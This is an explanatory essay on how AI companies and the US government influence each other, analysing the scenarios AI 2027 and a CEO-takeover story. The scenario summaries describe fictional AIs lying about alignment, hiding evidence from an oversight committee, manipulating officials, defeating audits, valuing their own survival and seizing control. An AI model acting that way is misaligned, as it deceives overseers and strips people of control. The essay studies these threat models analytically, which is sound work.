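# AI company influence over the US government: what AI scenarios assume and what has happened

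## How companies influence governments and how governments direct companies

A small number of companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems. The US government buys those systems, controls their export and increasingly treats them as a matter of national security. The companies lobby and advise the government, spend money on elections and supply much of what officials know about the technology. In 2025 and 2026, the two sides publicly pressured each other over military use, foreign access and the release of new models.

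A narrative scenario is a dated, concrete story of how AI development could unfold, which readers can check against events or use to test plans. Its writer eventually has to decide who prevails when the President and a lab (the usual shorthand for a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) want different things. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, the company keeps control of development while the government takes over security. Other scenarios give one side nearly all the control. Working out what would really happen requires defining some terms carefully and then examining the law.

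### Influence and capture

A company has influence when the government does something it would not have done without the company's action or position, whether or not the result is good. For example, a lab has influence if it persuades Congress to fund a useful testing institute or persuades Congress not to.

Capture is a narrower term than influence. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use it only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers, through some identifiable mechanism, produced that outcome. A bad rule that officials write with no help from industry is a policy failure but not capture, and a company that pushes hard for a rule that turns out to serve the public has influenced policy without capturing it. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable,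 since companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack.

Other writers define capture more broadly or more narrowly. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention, so almost all successful lobbying counts as capture. Commentators on AI often use the term only for the case that George Stigler described in 1971, in which established firms back strict rules, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out. The two-part definition also covers firms that lobby for weak rules or none. None of these definitions requires bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not be corrupt, and an official who has come to share the industry's outlook may be entirely honest.

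Capture is a narrower term than influence, and applying it requires a definition of the public interest. There is no agreed definition for AI (the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation), so two people can accept every fact about a case and still disagree about whether it amounts to capture. Influence is the better starting point because it is a question of fact, at least in principle.

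### The channels

Influence travels by several routes, and some leave far more evidence than others.

Lobbying is the most familiar way companies influence governments. Companies pay people to argue their case to officials in meetings, at dinners and in written comments. US law requires lobbyists to register and report, so the public can see roughly how much lobbying takes place, but seldom what was said. Campaign money also leaves records. Much of it now flows through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. A super PAC can influence a legislator it never helps, because the legislator knows it could spend against them.

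Companies can also influence governments through the people who work for them. Governments take on advisers from industry, some of whom keep their business interests while they serve. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, provides for a volunteer pool of executives whom the government can call into service. The revolving door is the wider movement of staff between government and the industry it oversees. It can affect policy before anyone changes jobs, if an official writes a rule with a future employer in mind.

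Information dependence is officials' reliance on a company for the facts they need to judge it. Officials mostly learn from the lab itself what its model did in testing, what data went into it and what the next one will probably be able to do. The lab can benefit without lying, by publishing flattering examples and leaving out the rest. Outside researchers are only a partial remedy, because many of them also depend on industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports, for example, that a prominent paper calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors.

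Structural power is influence that a company has without lobbying. Officials hold back because they fear that harming the company would drive away investment, lower the stock market or give China an advantage. A lobbyist who argues that regulation would hand the AI race to China is doing ordinary advocacy, but the company gains just as much if an official already believes this and drops the proposal before any lobbyist calls.

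### The government's levers

The government's tools differ in law, but most can only stop a company from doing something or cost it money, and very few can make it act.

**Contracts.** As a customer, the government can set contract terms and stop buying. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all of the department's AI contracts include language permitting "any lawful use". This conflicted with limits that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had written into its own contract. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced a separate measure. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) points out that neither man cited any legal authority. Losing government business on this scale hurts a company, but the government's purchasing power cannot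 oblige it to sign a contract and does not reach its private customers.

**Supply chain risk designations.** A designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from government work. Two statutes provide for designations. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Defense Secretary exclude firms from contracts for the most sensitive military information systems, those for intelligence, command and weapons, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The statute's definition of the risk concerns sabotage and similar subversion of a system, and the Secretary must complete set steps before designating anyone, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explained. The second statute, section 4713, is part of a separate federal purchasing law, and the law firm A&O Shearman warned contractors early on to follow the two cases separately.

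That advice turned out to be sound. A federal judge in San Francisco found the section 3252 designation of Anthropic unlawful in August 2026. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The surviving designation restricts use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the computer and communications trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling enlarges what can count as a supply chain risk. Even so, a designation only excludes a company from certain work, and the company can keep its product as it is and sell it to everyone else.

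**Export controls** restrict which goods and technology may go to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department can impose them very quickly by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a license. On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent one to Anthropic covering two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The license requirement applied to foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Commerce threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, including Americans.

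So one letter took a product off the market worldwide, although the letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why. Inside the United States, the rules treat a foreigner's access to technology as an export only if the technology is "released". Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The government would most likely reply that rivals can extract the technology through distillation, which means asking a model a vast number of questions and training their own on the answers. But the rules exempt software in the form that machines run, even though engineers can sometimes reverse-engineer it, so the mere possibility of extraction has not usually been enough to count as a release. Commerce withdrew the requirement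 less than three weeks after imposing it. It could not have used this power to make Anthropic build, sell or hand over anything.

The **Defense Production Act** is the only statute discussed here that lets the President direct private production for national defense. Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a President who wanted to seize a lab outright would need another law.

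What remains in Title I of the Act is a set of powers over orders and supplies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, takes them apart by asking what exactly the government wants:

- *The same product, sooner.* The government can put its orders ahead of everyone else's. This power is routine and well established.
- *The same product, on different terms.* Suppose officials want Claude without the contractual ban on uses such as autonomous weapons. They can say that the model is unchanged and only the terms differ. The company can say that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it sells no such thing as Claude without them. Rozenshtein finds the question open, with the breadth of the President's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary tilting it a little toward the government.
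- *A different product.* Forcing a lab to retrain a model so that it drops its built-in safeguards looks much more like demanding something the company does not make. By default, the regulations let a firm refuse such orders, and courts tend to distrust sweeping powers that officials find in vague wording. There may be a free speech objection as well.

Before using Title I, the President must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without appreciable hardship in the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A publicly sold model is hard to call scarce, though the computing capacity behind it may qualify. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would limit the priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters.

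Most of the Act's powers were due to end on 30 September 2026, until Congress moved the date to 11 December in a stopgap spending law. They have lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. A scenario in which the President invokes the Act at some later date assumes that Congress has kept renewing it.

**Advance access to models.** Officials who can examine a model before its public release can prepare for what it does, and perhaps hold it back. This is the least legally settled of the government's levers. President Biden's order used the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act, Title VII, to make labs report on training runs and safety test results. It gave the government no power to approve models, and it is no longer in force. In June 2026 Commerce came closer to a power of approval through the export letter. It authorized release of the restricted models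 to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so for a short time officials chose the customers. Labs that now give the government early access do so voluntarily, but they know that Commerce has issued such a letter.

Rozenshtein argued that for Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic to work, the company only had to believe he might win in court.

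### Why influence is hard to measure

Threats and silences make it hard to tell whether companies are influencing governments or governments are directing companies. Establishing influence requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Wei and colleagues used anonymous interviews partly because political influence is hard to measure quantitatively and most of the relevant information is private.

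In a hypothetical case, a Commerce official drafts a rule that gives labs 10 days to report dangerous test results. One lab asks for 30. The final rule gives all labs 30 days, and newspapers report that the lab won 20 extra days.

The same published rule could have come about in several ways. Perhaps Halden's lobbying did add 20 days to the reporting deadline. But perhaps the official's staff had already told her that they could not handle reports that quickly, and she would have chosen 30 days anyway, so Halden had no influence. Perhaps Halden wanted no rule at all and asked for 30 days because its lobbyists thought that was the most they could get. In that case, it got what it asked for but not most of what it wanted. Or perhaps the official first meant to require a license for every new model, but dropped the idea before drafting anything because she feared Halden would build its next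 data center abroad. Halden's influence would then have been much greater than a 20-day extension, and there would be no record of it.

Some evidence helps show who influenced whom, such as a draft that predates the meeting or a position that one side stated publicly before it knew what the other wanted. Open conflict helps most, since it shows that the two sides wanted different things. But public fights are a biased sample. They disproportionately happen where quiet influence has already failed, because a company that can get its way quietly has no reason to fight in public. Anyone who judged by lawsuits alone would probably think the companies weaker than they are. Government power can be hard to see too, because when a company gives in to a threat, the government doesn't need to issue an order that outsiders could find.

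### Two hypotheses and five questions

Scenarios might understate companies' leverage by depicting Presidents and officials who decide more independently of the labs than real ones do. They might also overstate government control by depicting officials who can direct a lab more quickly and precisely than the law and their own knowledge allow.

Either hypothesis can be true without the other. A President who owes the labs nothing may still have no clear legal power to make one of them retrain a model, and a lab that shaped many of the rules it lives under may still have to pull a product after a letter from the Commerce Department. Both hypotheses can also be true of different decisions. For example, companies may dominate the writing of domestic rules while the government dominates exports. The June letter is some evidence against the idea that scenarios overstate government control, since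 officials stopped distribution with a single action, but it is little evidence of whether they could have made Anthropic produce something.

Comparing cases, fictional and real, therefore means putting the same five questions to each.

1. *What did the company want?* Where possible the answer should come from something other than its formal request, for the reason Halden illustrates.
2. *What did officials want?* The government is rarely of one mind. The Pentagon, Commerce, the White House and Congress may each want something different, and a company can win by finding the office that agrees with it.
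3. *Who got their way?* Sometimes neither side does, and sometimes the two wanted much the same thing, which is no evidence of influence in either direction.
4. *Through which channel?* For a company this means one of the routes above, and for the government one of the levers. Where no channel is visible, structural power or an unspoken threat is a possible explanation, but so is coincidence.
5. *What limited the winner?* A court may strike down an order, a statute may expire, a rival lab may accept the terms that the first one refused, or the winner may simply need the loser's help the following month.

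## AI 2027: the company keeps control of development while the government takes over security

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes human ability by the end of 2027. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional US company that leads its American rivals by three to nine months, and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese competitor. It has two endings, both of which follow from a series of bargains between OpenBrain and the White House from February to October 2027. In one, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other a small committee controls AI.

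### How the authors arrived at the story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, who was studying computer science at Harvard. Their co-author Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They call the scenario their best guess and say they aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend what should happen. When they published it, they thought AI with general human ability was most likely to arrive in 2027, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

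AI 2027 was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until the story reached an ending. The draft was then scrapped and restarted many times. The ending in which the race continues came first, and the slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point. This method keeps each step consistent with the last, but it also carries early guesses through to the end. If the fictional President's advisers in February 2027 came from outside the tech industry, most of the later bargains would probably look different.

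*AI 2027* relies heavily on trends in computing power and benchmark scores for its forecasts through 2026, and warns that its later forecasts are much less certain. All the important bargains fall in that later period. There is no trend line for how a President treats an AI company, so for that the scenario draws on its writers' judgment, comments from more than 100 people and, according to its website, about 25 tabletop exercises.

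Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a tabletop exercise, in which people play the main actors in a crisis and decide what each would do. The dozen players included a President, a chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team ran 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months. The AI's abilities grew at the scenario's pace whatever the players did. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll gave his character values that put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

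Adler describes the exercise from the AI's side and doesn't say how the President or the company behaved. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the exercises forced them to be concrete, but they don't report how many players in the President's role nationalized OpenBrain and how many left it alone. Such a count would be the closest thing to data on the subject, although the results also depend heavily on how the organizers define the roles. In one of the group's later exercises, the organizers decided beforehand to make the US executive far more worried about AI, and more competent, than they expect the real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. When the organizers gave China those qualities instead, the AIs won easily, according to a participant.

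RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers six runs of a different game, in which the players are the President's national security team. In that game, the leading company announces that it has reached human-level AI, then asks the government for direct support. In AI 2027, OpenBrain never has to ask for anything so large and mostly tries to keep the White House content.

### The bargains of 2027

In AI 2027, the Defense Department hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. The scenario uses an "other transaction", a flexible type of contract outside the usual procurement rules, though without any confidence that this is the most likely arrangement. Most of the controls that the government later gains over OpenBrain come as changes to this contract.

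In January 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 triples the pace of the company's research. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and survive outside the company, and OpenBrain decides not to release it. About 200 employees and 50 officials know its full abilities. Fifteen of the officials work at the White House and five at the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body.

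OpenBrain briefs the government in February. AI 2027 explains that the executive branch is basically the only actor that can stop the company, and that it would be displeased to find out some other way. A footnote dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too out of the loop. It adds that the White House can cut red tape for OpenBrain, help with security, pre-empt state laws and perhaps slow the company's competitors.

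In AI 2027, one cabinet official raises the idea of nationalizing OpenBrain, but others think it premature. The President gets a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. He defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who warn that nationalizing would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's government contract. After Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, the White House puts military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team.

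In May the contract requires security clearances for anyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreign staff and people with suspect political views lose their roles or their jobs. So do employees who sympathize with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Officials therefore lose some of the people most likely to tell them when something is wrong with a model. Britain gets even less information, because OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the UK's testing institute before deployment but defined deployment as release to the public, which excludes models used only inside the company.

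By July the other American AI companies are falling behind and push for immediate rules to slow OpenBrain, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has the President's backing. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap version of its best model. Shortly before the release, an outside evaluator retrained the model on biological weapons data and found it frighteningly good at helping amateurs make such weapons. The government thinks there is a significant chance that terrorists could destroy civilization if they had the model's weights. No official in the story tries to hold the release back, although in June 2026 the real Commerce Department got two Anthropic models off the market with a single letter.

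In August, the President starts to worry and asks whether the AIs are really on America's side. OpenBrain tells him that its systems have passed extensive tests and are fully obedient. However, its own researchers can't tell whether Agent-3, which fabricated data less and less often during training, has become more honest or better at lying. The White House accepts OpenBrain's assurance. It also orders the company to restrict its internet connections further, and it wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy.

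In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the next model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The team wants to stop using it, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. The public finds out in October, when a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, which has begun to fear OpenBrain's power as well as its AI, expands the contract again to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. It considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense employee protests.

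The table answers the five questions for each of these decisions. Where AI 2027 doesn't state what OpenBrain wants, the entry is marked as a guess.

| Decision in 2027 | What OpenBrain wanted | What officials wanted | Who got their way | Channel | What limited the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: nationalization | To stay private, with the White House on its side | Divided, with most thinking it premature | OpenBrain | Advisers from the tech industry | New security terms in the contract |
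| February: response to the theft | Help with security (a guess) | No more thefts | Both | Military and intelligence staff inside the company | Training sites still had to exchange weights quickly |
| May: security clearances | To keep useful staff (a guess) | To stop leaks of research secrets | Officials | Defense contract | One spy stayed in place |
| July: rivals' request for rules | No such rules | The President sided with OpenBrain | OpenBrain | Standing with the President | The public disliked the company |
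| August: doubts about alignment | To keep developing | Reassurance, and a lead over China | OpenBrain | Information dependence | Officials began planning for a rogue AI |
| August: wiretaps and internet limits | Fewer restrictions (a guess) | To protect research secrets | Officials | Orders and surveillance | China already knew Agent-3's design |
| October: joint committee | To keep using Agent-4 | A say in a company they thought too powerful | Officials won seats | Contract, after a leak and public anger | The evidence came from OpenBrain's staff |
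| October: a new chief executive | To keep the current one | Someone they trusted | OpenBrain | Staff protests | The committee remained |

### How much the government really takes over

Until October, responsibilities are divided fairly clearly. Officials decide who may enter the building and what may leave it, and OpenBrain decides what to build, how fast, and when to sell it. But the government gets its way mainly where that does the company little harm. OpenBrain also wants protection from Chinese spies, and by May it has automated so much of its research that losing staff hurts it only somewhat. After the theft, the simplest robust fix would be to close every high-bandwidth connection out of the data centers. That would slow research too much, so the connections that training needs stay open, with more monitoring.

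Because most of the new controls are contract terms, they also need OpenBrain's agreement. The company never refuses, so the scenario includes no dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026. The President may only be getting concessions that the company was willing to make, even though he seems to be increasing his control.

The Oversight Committee gives officials a formal say in development for the first time, when they vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. But all their information comes from people who work for OpenBrain. Some of its researchers argue for stopping, while other researchers and executives argue for continuing. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring, which lets the company continue at nearly full speed.

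The failed attempt to replace the chief executive is harder to believe. Staff loyalty strengthens a company that needs its staff, but by June, four months earlier, most of OpenBrain's human employees can no longer usefully contribute to its research, so a walkout by them ought to do little damage. AI 2027 doesn't explain why the attempt fails anyway. Perhaps the White House fears embarrassment so soon after the leak, or perhaps the few researchers whose judgment still counts are among the protesters.

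### The two endings

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 against it in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would be enough to switch one ending to the other. AI 2027 doesn't specify how the officials and the executives voted, so readers can't tell whether the government or the company won in either ending.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 reads the company's internal messages, works out what evidence would make the committee intervene, and makes sure none turns up. It also promises to lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf. China offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods.

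That is the last time in this ending that the company visibly sways the President. Cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress soon get access to Agent-5, and almost everyone who has it uses it for hours a day. Agent-5 trades favors between them and slants its advice. By mid-2028 it controls nearly all of OpenBrain's computing power, and the people in charge almost always approve what it recommends. OpenBrain earlier had influence over officials because they depended on it for information. Now the company and the officials both depend on Agent-5, which gives it influence over both. AI 2027 says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. In 2030 a successor that Agent-5 designed with its Chinese counterpart kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

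In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, proves that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can check, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. To restore the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent.

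The scenario's notes make this closer to a merger, though it looks like the strongest act of government in the story. In August, when officials first consider the plan, AI 2027 warns in a footnote that it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the rival chief executives resisted, and suggests buying them off. In November the President does so. The rivals agree not to sue and to accept token payments, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The bargain matters because the Act no longer lets a President requisition property, so the government would start from a weak legal position if the rivals contested the plan.

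The enlarged committee has five to ten tech executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve any change to the rules that govern the AI's behavior, and members can read the logs of each other's conversations with it. Some members think about seizing power for themselves. In another scenario, a chief executive ends up ruling through the President. During the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties equal access to the AI. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control it, but the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and he wins the election. By then the leaders of the company and the government have become a single group, so it doesn't make much sense to ask which side steers the other.

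### Channels the story leaves out

AI 2027 leaves out campaign money. The candidates of 2028 all promise to be tough on OpenBrain, whose net approval is around minus 20 percent, but nobody seems to worry about what the company might spend on the race. The scenario does recognize that a superhuman campaign adviser could be worth more than donations. But its Vice President is running for office against the wishes of most voters, who want AI development to stop, and it would be useful to know how the company's spending might affect his choices.

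AI 2027 mentions lobbying twice, once when OpenBrain's rivals fail to get the rules they want in July and once when an AI does it. OpenBrain's executives talk directly to the President. The advisers who argue him out of nationalization are tech industry leaders, but AI 2027 doesn't say whether they own shares in OpenBrain, compete with it or sell it chips. They might give the same advice because they have a stake in the company or because they honestly believe it, and only the first would show that OpenBrain's money had bought influence.

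AI 2027 gives the courts one dismissive footnote and a few mentions of lawsuits that never happen. The pace of events is a fair reason to doubt that courts could keep up, since OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-4 in about eight months. But people sue over actions like the scenario's wiretaps on employees and seizure of rivals' data centers, and a judge can freeze a government order within days, long before ruling on whether it is lawful.

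Most of these omissions make the company look weaker than it would be. Lawsuits would mainly protect companies from orders, and donations and shareholdings would give officials more reasons to go along with the companies. Adding these to the scenario might not change much for OpenBrain, which gets nearly everything it wants anyway, but it could matter a lot to its rivals. In July, the rivals can compete for the President's favor only by asking for rules, while real companies in that position would have money, friends in Congress and lawyers.

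Structural power holds the bargains together, though AI 2027 doesn't use the term. Officials spare OpenBrain because they believe stopping it would hand the future to China, and they point to the booming stock market when the public gets angry.

### Whether it reads like a business plan

The blogger SE Gyges has argued that *AI 2027* is best read as a variation on OpenAI's business plan. In the scenario, the government closes OpenBrain's American rivals and gives OpenBrain their equipment, and the only AI that might turn out safe is American. On this reading, it is no accident that the safest future is also the most profitable one for a company that closely resembles OpenAI, Kokotajlo's former employer. Gyges adds that Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI over safety shows he disagreed with the company about something serious, but he may still share most of its other assumptions.

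A commenter, S.K., replied that the authors say outright that they hope their story does not come true, and that OpenBrain could equally be another company. S.K. also pointed out that the rivals don't simply vanish, since their projects merge into OpenBrain's and their researchers would probably join it. Gyges thought this made things worse, because absorbing competitors' staff as well as their hardware is an excellent result for a company. He also thought Google would have behaved differently, keeping its best model for internal use instead of selling it directly to the public.

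This is weak as a claim about motive, because a business plan would not normally show the product killing its customers, and even in the kinder ending OpenBrain's chief executive has to share power with his rivals and the President. Gyges's argument about the plot's effect is stronger. Once only one American company matters, helping it becomes the same as helping America, and officials have little reason to say no. Vance's comments after reading the scenario fit this concern. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI were getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He didn't rule out a pause, though, as a reader who cared only about the race might have.

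### One leader or several

Of AI 2027's assumptions, the single dominant company has held up worst. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that the race was closer than expected, with "more like a 0-2 month lead" between the top American companies. The paper lists this among many other results, but the narrower lead changes the politics of the story more than any of the benchmark scores do.

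In September 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. If the next American company is three to nine months behind OpenBrain, shutting OpenBrain down would leave China roughly one to seven months ahead of the best remaining American lab. That is a strong reason for the government to leave OpenBrain alone, even if the company's leaders don't lobby for it. If the next American company is at most two months behind, shutting OpenBrain down would leave the United States level with China or slightly ahead, so the President could cancel OpenBrain's contract, replace its chief executive or insist that it pause, and still have a lab at the front.

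A close race weakens each company's position against the government, because officials can take their business to a competitor and compare what several labs tell them about safety. It also lets officials pick winners. An early permit or a favorable export license makes little difference to the order of the race when one company leads by six months, but it might decide which company leads when three are a month apart. Companies would then have much more reason to court the President, so the channels of influence that the scenario leaves out would probably matter more.

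However, the industry as a whole may be harder to control, because overseeing OpenBrain alone would cover only one of several companies capable of building a dangerous model. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October training a weaker, safer system and loses its lead over DeepCent. If American rivals were a month behind, it would lose its lead at home as well, and its executives on the committee would have a stronger argument for voting against the slowdown. The deal that accompanies the use of the Defense Production Act would also be harder to reach. Chief executives who are far behind might give up their projects for a seat on the committee, but those about to take the lead would want much more, or would go to court.

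AI Futures Project's later version of the scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two closer rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind at the start of 2027. Ranking the companies at all may be too simple. A reader who commented on the grading exercise objected that no company is in the lead any more, since each is ahead in different areas. If so, the government's freedom to switch suppliers would depend on the job. A Pentagon office that needs the best hacking model might have only one supplier, while an agency that wants a general assistant could choose among several.

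## A scenario in which a chief executive ends up ruling through the President

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive either loses control to his own AI or shares power with his rivals and the President. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from October 2025, he gains sole control. Alex Kastner wrote the story with the AI 2027 team while on a training program for AI safety researchers, and kept OpenBrain, the dates and the speed of AI progress from the original. The story draws heavily on *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research institute. In this version, the government gains more and more formal power over OpenBrain, but by the end the chief executive makes the decisions for a President who is in charge only in name.

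### Four assumptions

The plot works only if four things are true:

1. *Alignment works.* Developers can give the most capable AIs the goals they intend.
2. *Goals are hard to inspect.* Nobody can tell with confidence what goals an AI has, either because the tests are too weak or because the company never runs the ones that would work.
3. *One company is far ahead.* OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to six months, and the United States leads China.
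4. *The chief executive wants power,* and he takes it when he gets the chance.

The first two are in tension, as Kastner admits. If developers can't tell what goals an AI has, they can't easily know that they gave it the right ones. Kastner thinks it is fairly common at the leading companies to believe both, though safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about alignment. If alignment fails, the chief executive's plan probably ends with the AI in charge, as in AI 2027's race ending. The commanding lead also looks doubtful, because the top American companies were so close together by early 2026.

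Kastner offers no evidence that a real chief executive would do this and leaves readers to judge. In a 2025 interview on episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson said he thinks company leaders will quite likely use their AI to gain a bit more power. He accuses Elon Musk of already doing so by altering the prompts of the chatbot Grok to promote political views that Musk likes. He thinks company leaders are less likely to decide on something as egregious as a coup.

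### What 2 to 20 percent means

AI Futures Project team members' guesses at the probability of a chief executive using AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent, provided that AI itself does not take over. These guesses cover any way a chief executive might do it, and the team thinks the probability would be higher if the guesses also counted small groups.

The team's estimate assumes that no AI takeover happens, so the overall chance of such a dictatorship is that estimate multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 10 percent ends up with 1.8 to 18 percent, and someone who puts it at 70 percent ends up with 0.6 to 6 percent. A pessimist about alignment can therefore accept the team's whole range and still think that power-hungry executives are a fairly small part of the problem.

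The proviso also leaves out plots that go wrong. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone who attempts a coup with AI makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it in check. An attempt that ended that way would count as an AI takeover. The 2 to 20 percent therefore covers only executives who succeed, and is a poor guide to how often one would try.

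Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States by anyone, including a President, at about 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He supposed that a coup needs a couple of uncertain steps, each around 40 percent likely, which gives 16 percent, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because the coup could run through either a company or the White House. He set no condition about AI takeover, so his figure and the team's don't measure the same thing, and neither is based on data.

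### From weekly briefings to the White House

In July 2027 the chief executive can see superintelligence coming, while officials still regard AI as a powerful but normal technology. He expects them to realize this soon, and then to nationalize OpenBrain, regulate it out of existence or use its AI for their own political ends. He wants to keep the government out, both because he wants cures for cancer and perhaps immortality for everyone and because he likes being in control.

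By August he briefs officials every week. As calls for oversight grow, he argues that oversight would slow progress while China is racing to catch up. This holds officials off only briefly, but long enough for him to secretly make OpenBrain's AIs loyal to him personally.

The government then does what the chief executive feared. An adviser tells the President that the country wouldn't let private companies control nuclear weapons and shouldn't let them control superhuman AI hackers. The President signs an executive order creating an Oversight Committee of officials and OpenBrain representatives, which reports to him and decides company matters by vote. The chief executive keeps a seat but loses his special access to the company's systems. But the AI that the committee oversees is already working for him. When a few members consider taking more power for themselves, the AI exaggerates the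 risks until they drop the idea.

Early in 2028 he turns to OpenBrain's American competitors. The committee and OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-5, lobby the government to put all US computing power into a single project, supposedly to protect the lead over China. The President uses the Defense Production Act to do it, and the government presents the result as a roughly equal partnership between companies. The rival chief executives distrust him and demand that their own AIs audit OpenBrain's. Officials agree, but Agent-5 is so much more capable than the AIs testing it that the audit finds nothing. The rivals still object, and everyone else attributes their objections to envy.

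Agent-5 spreads through the economy, the government and the military during 2028. It writes speeches and gives advice for anyone ambitious, but it gives the chief executive better help and slants social media in his favor. A member of the previous administration who is close to him wins the presidential election and appoints him special adviser. AI Futures Project compares the post with Peter Thiel's role in the first Trump administration and Musk's at the start of the second. The chief executive then replaces the other presidential advisers one by one with people loyal to him.

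By now the chief executive could probably stage a coup, but he doesn't need to. He resembles a Japanese shogun, who governed while an emperor kept the throne. When China wants to divide Earth and space into spheres of influence, its diplomats settle the terms with him, and the two heads of state meet afterwards to shake hands. Congress passes a disastrous law, then backs down when he urges it to. The public first treats his dominance as a joke and then gets used to it.

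### Which steps need superhuman AI

Much of this plot uses channels that exist now. The table separates them from what only a superhuman AI could contribute.

| Step | Ordinary channel | What superhuman AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings, August 2027 | Private access to officials and the argument about China | Nothing |
| Oversight Committee, late 2027 | None, since officials win the formal contest | Manages the committee's members and stays loyal to the chief executive |
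| Merger of rivals, early 2028 | Lobbying on national security grounds | Sways the committee and defeats the rivals' audit |
| Election, late 2028 | Publicity, speechwriting and friendship with a candidate | Slants social media and undermines opponents without being caught |
| Post as special adviser | Presidential appointment | Nothing |
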